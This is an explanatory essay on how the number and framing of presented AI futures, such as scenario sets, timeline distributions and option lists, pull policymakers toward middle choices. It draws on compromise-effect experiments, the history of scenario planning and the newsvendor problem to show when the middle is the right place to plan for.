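# How the number and framing of presented futures shifts choices about AI policy

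## What it means to present futures as a set

Governments, companies and research institutes have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) years before they can know what it will be able to do. Their advisers therefore tend to present the future as a set, such as a few scenarios, a range of possible dates, a scale of capability levels, or a short list of policies. Someone then has to turn the set into one plan, and it is tempting to choose something near the middle.

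Suppose an official in a labour ministry must set a budget for retraining displaced workers up to 2030. Her advisers give her three scenarios, using levels of AI capability from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the medium one, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fast one, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. She might base the budget on the medium scenario because it sounds moderate, is easy to defend in a meeting, and should not be wrong by much if it proves wrong. These reasons support different conclusions, and whether any of them holds depends on what kind of set the three scenarios form.

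### Four kinds of set

A *scenario set* is several described futures shown together for planning, with or without probabilities. Planners use it to test a plan. The official asks how her budget would fare in each of the three worlds, and changes it if it would fail in any of them. The Government Office for Science left UK government policy responses out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed.

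Its set also divides the three speeds of progress, slow, medium and fast, into five scenarios. In one of the slow scenarios, AI still displaces a considerable number of workers; in one of the medium ones, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear. Ordering the scenarios by speed therefore doesn't order them by job losses, so a medium-speed scenario may not be the middle one for an official who cares about retraining. A *one-dimensional set*, whose items differ only in degree along one scale, has an obvious middle, but other sets have one only after somebody has decided which scale counts.

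A *timeline distribution* spreads probability over the dates on which a defined event could happen. It is for questions of timing, such as how soon a retraining scheme must be running. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it does come, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

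*Capability tiers* are named levels of AI ability or risk to which a company or regulator attaches rules or safeguards. The company or regulator decides in advance what will happen when a system reaches a level, so nobody has to forecast when it will. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and vision. These scores would become tiers only if rules or safeguards were attached to them, for example if a government required an outside security audit of every system that reached 4 in problem solving.

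An *option list* is the set of policies from which a decision-maker or survey respondent has to choose. The official's list might be no new money, places for 50,000 workers, or places for 500,000. She can choose which of these policies to adopt, but she can't choose which future in a scenario set will happen. The two are easy to confuse. If her advisers print low, middle and high budgets beside the slow, medium and fast scenarios, the layout suggests that each budget suits the scenario beside it, even though nobody has argued that it does.

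### Choosing, believing and rating the middle

*Defaulting to the middle* means choosing, believing or planning for the middle item of a set because it is in the middle. An official who works through all three scenarios and chooses the middle budget because it does best has not defaulted to the middle.

People use "going for the middle" for at least three acts. The first is choosing the middle option, as when the official funds 50,000 places. One cause of this is the compromise effect, in which an option gains choice share (the percentage of people who pick it) when an added option makes it the middle one. The second is believing the middle forecast, as when she thinks the medium scenario will happen. The third is rating something at the middle of a scale, as when a survey asks her how fast AI will progress, from 1 (very slowly) to 5 (very fast), and she ticks 3.

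An official could do some of these and not others. Suppose she gives the slow scenario 45%, the medium one 10% and the fast one 45%, because she thinks AI progress will either stall or accelerate itself. Asked for a rating, she may well tick 3, since her expectations average out there. She may also fund 50,000 places, because she can expand or shrink the scheme later. Yet she considers the medium scenario the least likely of the three. Suppose her colleague is 60% confident in the medium scenario. He might still want 500,000 places rather than the middle option, because he fears mass unemployment without a scheme far more than he fears wasting money.

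A 3 on a five-point scale is especially hard to interpret. It can mean "medium speed", "I have no idea" or "it depends on the industry". So a researcher who counts which budgets people pick learns little about which future they expect, and one who collects ratings may learn little about their budget choices or their expectations.

### The several middles of one distribution

A timeline distribution poses a problem because it has more than one middle. Suppose a forecaster tells the official that AI able to do most office work has a 10% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, 50% by the start of 2033 and 90% by the start of 2055. These dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, where a *percentile* is the date by which a given share of the probability has accumulated. The 50th percentile is the *median*. The period from 2028 to 2055 is an *80% interval*, meaning that the forecaster gives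 an 80% chance that the AI arrives within it, with 10% left over at each end.

This distribution is skewed, with 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and another 40% spread over the 22 years after it. Arrival dates often have this shape because something that has not happened yet can arrive very late but no earlier than today. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, adds that computing power and the human research workforce grow more slowly in later years of the projection, which spreads the late part of the forecast over more years.

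Calculating the *mean* (the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability) or the *mode* (the most likely date) from three percentiles requires assuming a shape for the probability distribution. The figures below assume a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time, measured from mid-2026, follows a bell curve.

| Candidate for "the middle" | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 |
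| Median | 2033 |
| Mean | 2039 |
| Midpoint of the 80% interval | mid-2041 |

A briefing could present any of the four as the middle, and they span some thirteen years. The mode is at the early edge of the interval. It is the most likely single year, but it has only about a 10% chance, and the chance of a later arrival is about 80%. By contrast, the chance that AI of this kind arrives before the mean date is roughly 72%. The midpoint is merely the average of the two dates a reader sees in "2028 to 2055".

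A *central estimate* is the single number used to summarize a forecast, usually its median, mean or mode. The choice among them determines how much the far tail affects the estimate. If the forecaster moves the latest tenth of outcomes back another twenty years, the mean moves by two years and the median stays at 2033. If she allows any chance that the event never happens, the mean is no longer finite.

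In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median date for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If one treats the panel's medians as a single person's forecast, the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the chance by 2050 is half that, or 40%. The chance would reach 50% somewhat later. The range from 2039 to 2065 is a 50% interval; an 80% interval would be wider.

### Forecasts and scenarios

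A forecast assigns a probability to a claim about what will happen, so events can later count for or against the forecaster. About 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives a forecast of this kind. The forecasters all expected that AI good enough to replace a company's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Previously, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at one laboratory. Forecasters are supposed to change their probabilities in this way when new evidence comes in.

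A scenario is a description of how the world could turn out. Its author claims that it is plausible and coherent, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely. The Government Office for Science treated estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of its work. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their four scenarios, which range from stalled to accelerating progress. They judged only that the evidence was too weak to discount any of them. An official who treats the medium scenario in such a set as the probable one is making her own judgment, not reporting one made in the source.

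Assigning probabilities to scenarios also raises logical problems. Probabilities add up to 100% only if the possibilities exclude one another and cover every outcome, but the British scenarios overlap by design. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, or to move from one to another. Each detail a writer adds to a scenario can also only lower the chance that all of it comes true, so a full narrative of 2030 has a probability close to zero however good it is. To be useful, a probability has to apply to the broad class of futures that the narrative represents.

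One way round this is to ask which scenario will fit best. *Introducing LEAP*, which announces the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reports that the average expert gives a 28% chance to slow progress by 2030 and 23% to rapid progress. To produce these figures, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. That makes the scenarios mutually exclusive, but a predicted share of votes is not quite a probability. An expert who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose moderate progress answers 60%, even though she has no doubt that it will get the most votes.

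A scenario need not have a probability, but a planner can give it one. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, counts scenarios as forecasts in a broad sense, because each expresses an expectation that depends on assumptions. He had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities, and was arguing against a tradition that had ruled out probabilities almost from the start.

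### Where scenario planning came from

That tradition began with Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. The magazine strategy+business dates its beginnings to the late 1940s, when Kahn started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Millett recounts that Kahn used such stories in the 1950s to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn's scenarios were hypothetical sequences of events, like a film synopsis. He insisted that they were not predictions and saw no use for probabilities in them.

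The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. In 1965 it introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that the world would go on much as before. Pierre Wack, then a planner at its French subsidiary, wanted something better. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, he and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn ran in 1967 at the Hudson Institute, with scenarios reaching to the year 2000. Wack and Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, then began using "scenarios" to mean alternative states of the world at a future date, regardless of the steps that led there. Most AI scenarios for 2030 also take this form. Wilson's team at first attached intuitive probabilities to its scenarios, but Wack refused to do so because numbers would have made his look like the forecasts he wanted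 managers to stop relying on.

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes a disappointing early attempt in which his French team crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the regulation of the oil market, and got four scenarios that were no help in making decisions. By 1972 he was building sets differently, and he showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In one family, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, and Wack included these scenarios largely so that managers would see how hard they were to believe. One of them required three miracles at once. Another, in which the world muddled through, was one he could not rationally justify, but a manager looking for the most moderate of the six would probably have chosen it.

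Shell's reputation for foresight, which dates from the disruption in the autumn of 1973, deserves some suspicion. Wack himself reported that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had acted on the scenarios. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, found no solid examples of the company anticipating events better than its rivals. They credit scenarios with making managers more comfortable with an open future, a benefit that is harder to check.

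Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell's team produced six or seven scenarios at a time in its early years. By the mid-1970s three were common, which tempted managers to take a "middle way" as their best guess. From 1989 the usual number was two. Wilkinson and Kupers had interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, so the observation comes from people who watched it happen. But they don't say how many managers did this, or compare it with what the same managers would have done with two scenarios or four.

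## How strongly people are drawn to the middle option

Marketing researchers routinely make the comparison that is missing for Shell's managers. They show one group two products, show another group the same two plus a third, and count what each group picks. Much of the evidence on how strongly people are drawn to the middle option comes from experiments like this with cameras, calculators and mouthwash.

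### The compromise effect

Many models of choice assume the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the choice between A and B should not depend on whether C is also available. If people split evenly between A and B, and C is then added, some will choose C, but the rest should still split evenly. The *compromise effect* breaks this rule because adding C makes B the middle option, which makes B more popular relative to A.

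In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) demonstrated the effect with Minolta cameras, using pictures, descriptions and prices from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 people chose between a basic camera and a mid-priced one. Another group of 115 could also choose the top model.

| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer | Share with three, if the independence rule held |
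|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $169.99 | 50% | 22% | 39.5% |
| Mid-priced | $239.99 | 50% | 57% | 39.5% |
| Top model | $469.99 | – | 21% | 21% |

The mid-priced camera's *relative share*, which counts only the people who picked one of the two cheaper cameras, rose from 50% to 72% (57 out of 79). Its *absolute share*, which counts everyone, rose only from 50% to 57%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

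Differences in taste can break the independence rule without anyone being inconsistent. When a top model is added, people who like expensive cameras might switch to it from the mid-priced one while bargain hunters stay with the basic one. The mid-priced camera should then lose the most buyers, but the basic one did.

The effect looks smaller when measured in spending. People spent an average of $205 in the first group and $273 in the second, but the second group's average would still have been $261 if the top model had drawn buyers evenly from the other two. Most of the increase came from people choosing the top model.

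Simonson and Tversky's cameras differed in both price and quality, but Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues also apply the term "compromise effect" to choices among options that can be ordered on a single scale, such as price, quantity, size or intensity. The labour official's three retraining budgets can be ordered this way.

The compromise effect is easy to confuse with the *attraction effect*, in which the added option is plainly worse than one of the others. Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and some of them received what they chose. In the first group, which had only these two options, 36% chose the pen. A second group could also choose a pen that the researchers had picked for its ugliness; 2% chose it, and 46% chose the Cross pen. The difference between 36% and 46% is of borderline statistical significance, but the same pattern appeared with microwave ovens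 and paper towels.

The ugly pen was a decoy that almost nobody wanted, whereas a fifth of people chose the top camera. A list of policy options could produce either effect, since a badly designed version of a policy makes a well-designed one look good, and a bolder version makes the original look moderate.

Some researchers question how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) questions its practical significance, on the grounds that the effect depends on highly stylized descriptions of the options. In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth give the example of television sets, for which the effect disappears when people see pictures of varying haziness instead of a rating such as 5.5 out of 10.

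### The early experiments

Simonson (1989) named the compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons*. He asked 372 marketing students to choose among televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwashes. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was not, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

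The effect varies a good deal around the average. Simonson arranged five calculators in order, from few functions and rare breakdowns to many functions and frequent breakdowns, and showed each student three neighbouring models. The 16-function calculator got 48% of choices when it was the middle model and 26% when it was at an end. The 24-function calculator got 45% in the middle, 36% at one end and 47% at the other. In the set where it got 47%, only 5% of students chose the model at the opposite end.

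The battery experiment bears more directly on policy briefings because some of the options it described were out of stock. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. When they saw only these two, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. Its share was 66% when the page also described an out-of-stock 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, and 40% when the out-of-stock battery was a riskier 16-hour one. So a briefing that describes a policy the government has already ruled out might still affect the choice among the rest.

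In their later experiments, Simonson and Tversky often found that people avoided only one end of the set. When people chose between a cheap Emerson cassette player and an expensive Sony, they split 51% to 49%. When a mid-priced Sony was added, 48% chose it, and the Emerson's share fell to 9% while the expensive Sony's fell only to 43%. Simonson and Tversky called this pattern *polarization*, and used *extremeness aversion* as the general term for avoiding one end or both. They speculated that shoppers care more about quality than price because quality is the purpose of buying something, while price is only the means.

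If officials treat protection for workers as shoppers treat quality, adding a middle budget could make them less likely to choose no new money but barely reduce support for the largest budget. An adviser who assumed that adding a third option always favors the middle one would not expect this.

### The size of the effect

The size of the effect in the camera experiment depends on how it is measured. The mid-priced camera's relative share rose by 22 points and its absolute share by 7. Its final share of 57% was also 24 points above the third expected if people picked at random. This last comparison is the weakest of the three, since the middle camera may have been the best one for most people.

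*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) pools 142 experimental observations and examines all three kinds of measure. People chose middle options significantly more often than other options, but the strength of the effect varied with experimental design by up to three times its average size. The measures sometimes gave conflicting results, even on which conditions strengthen the effect.

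Extremeness aversion was less likely when options traded price against quality, when the products were ones people use up quickly, and when researchers compared a set of two with a set of three. It was more likely when the options differed on more dimensions, when their attributes were not numerical, when the products were practical rather than enjoyable, and when the added option was at the high-quality end. A typical policy choice has features from both lists, since it involves many considerations, often expressed in words, and also sets cost against benefit. The meta-analysis therefore gives no clear reason to expect a larger or smaller effect in policy than in shops.

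*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, covered 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, the middle option gained both relative and absolute share. It was more likely to gain absolute share when researchers compared two different sets of three options, as Simonson did with calculators, than when they added a third option to a pair.

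*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations across the compromise, attraction and similarity effects. In the similarity effect, a new option takes share mainly from the one it most resembles. All three effects were robust in relative share, but the compromise and attraction effects only weakly influenced absolute share.

People drafting a list of options will usually care about the middle option's absolute share, because it corresponds to the chance that the middle policy gets chosen. On this evidence, adding an extreme option reliably increases the middle option's support relative to the option at the other end. It is much less certain to increase the middle option's absolute share, because some people will choose the new option.

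Cai and Pleskac also note that nearly all the studies used one arrangement of options, so the pooled results may not apply to others. Set size complicates the picture further. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets.

### Why people choose the middle

Simonson and Tversky base their explanation on *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. They suggest that people treat an option's disadvantages relative to the other options as losses. An option at either end of the range has one large disadvantage, while the middle option has only small ones.

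The official's budgets can illustrate their model. Suppose she scores each one out of 10 for money saved and out of 10 for workers protected. No new money scores 10 and 0, 50,000 places score 5 and 5, and 500,000 places score 0 and 10. In the model, she values each score by how far it is above the lowest one on the list for that measure, and each extra point adds less value than the one before. Taking the square root of the difference is a simple way to represent this.

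If only the two cheaper budgets are on the list, the lowest scores are 5 for savings and 0 for protection. Each budget is 5 points above the lowest score on one criterion and equal to it on the other, so each is worth √5, or about 2.2, and she has no preference. Adding the third budget lowers the lowest savings score to 0. The middle budget is now worth √5 + √5, or about 4.5, and each of the others is worth √10, or about 3.2. She now prefers the middle budget, although its scores haven't changed.

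If this explanation is right, people should favour the middle option even when nobody will see their choice and the list gives them no new information. If they are loss-averse about only one criterion, they should avoid only one of the extreme options, as the cassette player results suggest.

Simonson had earlier proposed that people who can't settle on a preference look for the option they have the best reasons to choose, and that being a compromise is one such reason. He expected the effect to be stronger among people who had to answer for their choices. To test this, he promised some students confidentiality and told others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification.

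In a pilot study with 147 students, the pull toward the middle option was significantly stronger among those who expected scrutiny. In the main study, the difference averaged 2.6 points and was not significant. The warning that students might have to justify their choices may have been too weak, since those who received it rated the likelihood of having to do so at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. At Simonson's own university, where students seem to have taken the warning more seriously, the difference was significant.

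Simonson then asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They expected less criticism of middle options, but they didn't think these would be easier to justify. When he asked whom they would be more likely to criticize, 65 named a person who tends to avoid the middle and 35 a person who tends to choose it. Some called the habitual compromiser "wishy washy". People may therefore choose the middle option to avoid criticism, even if they have no better argument for it.

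People don't seem to choose the middle option to save effort. Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud while choosing. When they picked the middle option, 71% of the transcripts were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they picked another option. They were also more likely to say the decision was hard when they picked the middle option.

A more charitable explanation is that people learn something from the list of options. Birger Wernerfelt, Emir Kamenica, and Shlomi Sher with Craig McKenzie have developed versions of this idea. *Extending Compromise Models* summarizes one by Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer, in which shoppers are unsure how much of an attribute they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They infer what other people want from the products on offer. Someone who doesn't know how much memory a computer needs, but knows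 she is an average user, can sensibly buy the middle model.

On this account, the effect should disappear when people have nothing to learn from the list. Simonson told his students the range of each attribute across the whole market and still found the effect. Simonson and Tversky also found it when people looked at five cameras, including all three from the original experiment, before choosing from two or three of them. These results count against the idea that people are merely learning what is on the market, but they don't fully rule out inference, because people could still take the final shortlist as a hint about what others buy.

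In policy work, an option's position in the middle often does carry useful information. If the official's advisers first worked out how many retraining places the country needs and then added a smaller and a larger scheme for comparison, the middle budget is in effect their recommendation, and she has good reason to give it weight. If they just picked three round numbers, its position gives her no reason to favor it. She can ask them how they chose the options.

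People might also choose the middle partly out of habit. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that treats extremeness aversion as ingrained, and mentions earlier twin research in which Simonson and Sela found that it may be heritable.

Experiments on perception could in principle help separate these explanations, since judging the size of a shape involves no market and little need for excuses. *Not Just for Consumers* reports compromise, attraction and similarity effects in a simple perceptual task. But Spektor and colleagues conclude that no study using the standard task, in which people pick the largest rectangle, has found a significant compromise effect. The evidence is in dispute, so it would be unwise to use it to favour one explanation.

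### Avoiding extremes when giving a number

People also avoid extremes when they estimate a number. *Anchoring* is people's tendency to make estimates too close to a number they have already considered. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, by Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, reports seven studies with 5,279 participants that tested whether people anchor partly because they want to avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

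In one of the studies, 1,165 people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. Their predictions could differ from the expert's by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number, and they knew this. People with a limit of 6 moved the full 6 points 44% of the time, while people with a limit of 15 moved at least 6 points 57% of the time, even though the payment rule gave people with the lower limit more reason to move that far.

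A phone number contains no information about basketball, so reasonable inference does not explain the result. To test whether people were instead anchoring on the highest and lowest numbers they saw, Lewis and colleagues showed 1,186 people the same scale and varied only which numbers they could select. People were again less willing to make a given adjustment when it was closer to their limit.

An official who wants to revise her advisers' date for advanced AI is in a similar position. Suppose their central estimate is 2033 and she is inclined to say 2036. If the briefing gives a range from 2030 to 2036, her date is at the edge, but if the range is 2028 to 2055, it looks moderate. The basketball study suggests that she would change the estimate less if she saw the narrower range. Unlike the participants, she would have some reason to do so, because a forecaster's range is evidence about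 the date.

The effect is modest. If adjustments above 6 points are counted as 6, people with the lowest limit moved 3.9 points on average and those with the highest limit moved 4.4.

### When the pull weakens or reverses

The layout of a table can reverse the compromise effect. In experiments that Spektor and colleagues review, people favoured the middle option when each option had its own row. The effect reversed when the same information was presented with each option in its own column. Policy briefings use both layouts, so two departments could get different results from the same three options.

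The effect also weakens when people have to decide quickly, which fits Simonson's finding that people who chose the middle had thought longer. It reverses when people learn about gambles by seeing a run of outcomes instead of reading a description. Officials can't experience several versions of 2030 and have to rely on descriptions, so in this respect AI scenarios resemble the experiments that produce the effect.

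The evidence on words and pictures is mixed. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found extremeness aversion more likely with non-numerical attributes, while Spektor and colleagues report that context effects in choices between lotteries are weaker when colours and shapes replace the numbers. The results may differ because words such as "basic" and "standard" make the order of the options obvious, while a coloured rectangle does not. If so, replacing numbers with verbal labels in a briefing would not make readers less drawn to the middle option.

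An option at one end of the range can also look like the compromise if its ratings are equal. In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, Chernev (2004) asked 360 students to choose among products with two ratings on the same scale. When no product had equal ratings, 44.4% chose the middle one. When a product at one end had equal ratings, such as 60 and 60, only 21.1% chose the middle one and most chose the balanced one. Similarly, if a briefing scores policies from 1 to 5 on two criteria, a policy that scores 3 on both could look moderate wherever it is on the list.

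Real stakes seem to reduce the middle option's appeal without removing it. In experiments where people had to buy what they chose, the marketing researcher Holger Müller found that the middle option still gained relative share overall. The gain was strong among people who cared most about quality, but weak and not significant among the price-conscious. Context also has less influence when people state how much they would pay than when they choose between options, according to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*.

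Simonson and Tversky expected people with firm preferences, such as those who always buy the same brand, to be less affected. That seems likely, but their experiments didn't test it. There is less reason to think that age or seniority weakens the effect. Neumann and colleagues found no significant difference between undergraduates and other groups, and Simonson and Tversky repeated several of their problems with business executives. Neither result settles what happens when experts choose within their own field.

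### From shoppers to officials

An official usually has more time than a shopper, which should strengthen the effect, and more at stake, which should weaken it. She also has to answer for her decision, which could push her towards the middle option or away from it, because Simonson's argument depends on what she knows about the people who will judge her. If she doesn't know what the minister wants, choosing the middle budget limits how far wrong she can be. But if she knows the minister wants 500,000 places, she has good reason to recommend that number wherever it falls on the list. According to *Context Effects without Context* (2005), the effect of having to justify a choice also depends on whether one of the options is balanced.

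Many policy decisions are also negotiations between departments. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, had pairs of people bargain for real money over a short list of possible deals. One list had two deals, the first paying 40 to one player and 60 to the other, and the second paying them 60 and 40. Adding a third deal that paid them 80 and 20 made the 60–40 deal the compromise. Under some conditions, the absolute share of pairs agreeing on a deal rose once it was the compromise. The effect was harder to find when the list included an equal split, because many pairs chose that. Departments may have their own focal points, such as last year's budget, which would make an option's position matter less.

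Galeotti and colleagues also list studies that found compromise or attraction effects in hiring, elections and legal judgments, so these effects extend beyond shopping. But people in such experiments typically have to choose from a fixed list. An official can ask for a fourth budget, or for 100,000 places instead of 50,000, and it is still unclear how much this freedom weakens the pull of the middle option.

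An official who has no firm view and is reading a short list of options in order of size would probably also be drawn to the middle one. The 17.5 points from Simonson's students is not a usable estimate of how strong that effect would be, because it is an average across several kinds of product and the students had nothing to lose by choosing the wrong one.

The evidence is thinner still for scenarios, because an official who treats the medium one as her best guess is forming a belief rather than choosing a product. The basketball predictions are closer to that, as is a game used in *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments* (Cai and Pleskac, 2025), in which balloons drift down towards rectangles and the first rectangle to catch one wins. Adding a third rectangle changed how people judged the other two, in much the same way whether the task concerned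 preference, perception or belief. The scenarios on either side of the medium one may therefore plausibly affect how likely it seems, but neither experiment asked people to judge a described future.

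## Working out whether the middle is the right place to plan for

An official may be right to plan for the medium scenario even if she chose it for a poor reason. That depends on how accurate the middle forecast is likely to be and how bad it would be to err in each direction.

### The case for the middle

Averaging several forecasts usually gives a smaller error than picking one of them, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose two forecasters expect AI that can do most office work in 2030 and 2040, and it arrives in 2034. Their forecasts are off by four and six years, but the average, 2035, is off by only one. If the AI arrives in 2045 instead, both forecasts were too early, so their errors don't cancel, and the average is off by ten years, the same as the average of the two errors. An average can be less accurate than the best forecast, but its error is never larger than the forecasts'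 average error. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is better therefore has good reason to use the average.

The gain can be large among professionals. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* reports that two corrections cut the average error in analysts' probability judgments by 61%. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combined them across analysts, so averaging accounts for only part of the improvement.

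This is a good argument for using the median of an expert panel as a forecast, but a weaker one for believing the medium scenario in a scenario set, because that scenario usually isn't an average of anyone's forecasts.

A good central estimate is also the right thing to plan for if mistakes in either direction do equal harm. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains how the best estimate depends on the way harm grows with the size of the miss. The median is best if harm grows in proportion to the miss. The mean is best if it grows with the square of the miss, so that being four years out is sixteen times as bad as one year out. The mode is best only if a near miss is as bad as a large one. For the skewed forecast described earlier, these three dates span eleven years, so even an official for whom mistakes in either direction are equally harmful has to know how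 the harm grows.

### The planning-date rule

Preparing for advanced AI too late will often cost much more than preparing too early. Suppose the official has to decide when a retraining scheme should be ready. Each year the scheme is ready before anyone needs it costs *E* in idle trainers and empty classrooms. Each year people need it before it is ready costs *L* in long spells of unemployment.

To find the cheapest date, imagine her putting it off one year at a time. Let *p* be the probability that the AI has arrived by the date she is considering. If it has arrived, another year's delay costs her *L*. If it hasn't, the delay saves her *E*. Delay is worthwhile as long as the expected saving, (1 − *p*)*E*, is larger than the expected cost, *pL*. Since *p* rises as the date gets later, she should stop where the two are equal:

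*p* = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

The best date to be ready is therefore the date when the probability that the AI has arrived reaches this value. The table applies this rule to the same forecast. The 25% row uses the lognormal curve from earlier.

| Cost of a late year | Probability of arrival by the best date | Best date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of an early year | 90% | 2055 |
| Same as an early year | 50% | 2033 |
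| Three times an early year | 25% | mid-2029 |
| Nine times an early year | 10% | 2028 |

Ignoring the mistake can be expensive. If each year of being ready too early costs £10 million and each year of being late costs £90 million, being ready in 2028 has an expected cost of about £116 million, compared with about £228 million for 2033. But nearly all of the £116 million pays for a scheme that nobody needs yet. An official who follows the rule and chooses 2028 has a 90% chance of being ready too soon, and an auditor who looks only at what happened will probably accuse her of waste.

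The rule also works if the AI may never arrive, because delay avoids *E* in that case too. Treated as one person's forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). An official for whom being ready a year late is four times as bad as being ready a year early should therefore be ready in 2039, eleven years before the survey's median date.

The rule assumes that each year she is late does the same harm. If most of the harm comes in the first year, or can't be undone, she has to work out the expected harm for each date separately. The rule also assumes that she can be ready whenever she likes. If she is planning at the end of 2026, a scheme that takes two years to build can't be ready for the start of 2028, so the best she can do is start now.

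People's forecast ranges also tend to be too narrow, which is a particular problem for a planner who relies on the early end. According to *Unpacking the Future*, people's 90% intervals typically contain only 50–60% of outcomes. If the misses fall equally on both sides, 20–25% of outcomes come before the early end of the range, when only 5% should. An official for whom being late would do serious harm should therefore aim for a date somewhat earlier than the stated 10th percentile, unless the forecaster has a good record with such ranges.

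### What people do when the costs are unequal

The planning-date rule is a version of the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold copy, the seller should order enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. If an unsold copy costs three times as much as a missed sale, the seller should order only enough for a 25% chance.

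Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem*, gave people this kind of problem and told them the odds. People ordered too little of the high-profit products and too much of the low-profit ones, so both errors moved their orders toward average demand. Risk aversion and loss aversion could not explain this pattern. It fit a wish to reduce the gap between the order and actual demand, which would be sensible if ordering too much cost the same as ordering too little.

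*Replication Report* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with university students and got the same result. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) pooled 24 papers and found that average orders reliably fall between average demand and the best order.

These experiments resemble the official's problem more than the camera experiments do. Like someone choosing an order quantity, she picks a date without a short list of options from which she could reasonably infer a recommendation. The newsvendors had better information than she has, since they knew the odds and the costs. Practice may help. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a newer paper by Deck, which reports that experience minimizes the effect. But the official can prepare for advanced AI only once, so she can't learn from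 repeated attempts the way a shopkeeper learns from last week's unsold stock.

### Comparing policies across scenarios

Policies often differ in more than their timing, so choosing a date isn't enough. Suppose the official is comparing three policies. Under Policy P, the official extends existing courses and otherwise waits. Policy Q adds standby contracts with colleges, so that the scheme can grow quickly. Policy R pays for 500,000 places now.

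The next table shows an invented loss for each policy in each scenario. The number in brackets is the policy's *regret*, which is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that scenario. Regret measures how much loss the official could have avoided by knowing the future.

| Policy (illustrative losses) | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
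| P | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | 15 (11) | 11 |
| Q | 3 (1) | 3 (2) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| R | 8 (6) | 6 (5) | 4 (0) | 6 |

An official who plans for the middle scenario will choose P, and an official who picks the option that is best in the most scenarios will too, since P is best in two of the three. But Q is never far from the best, and its maximum regret is smaller than that of P, R or an even mix of the two. If the mix produced the average of their losses, it would lose 5, 3.5 and 9.5 in the three scenarios, and its maximum regret would be 5.5.

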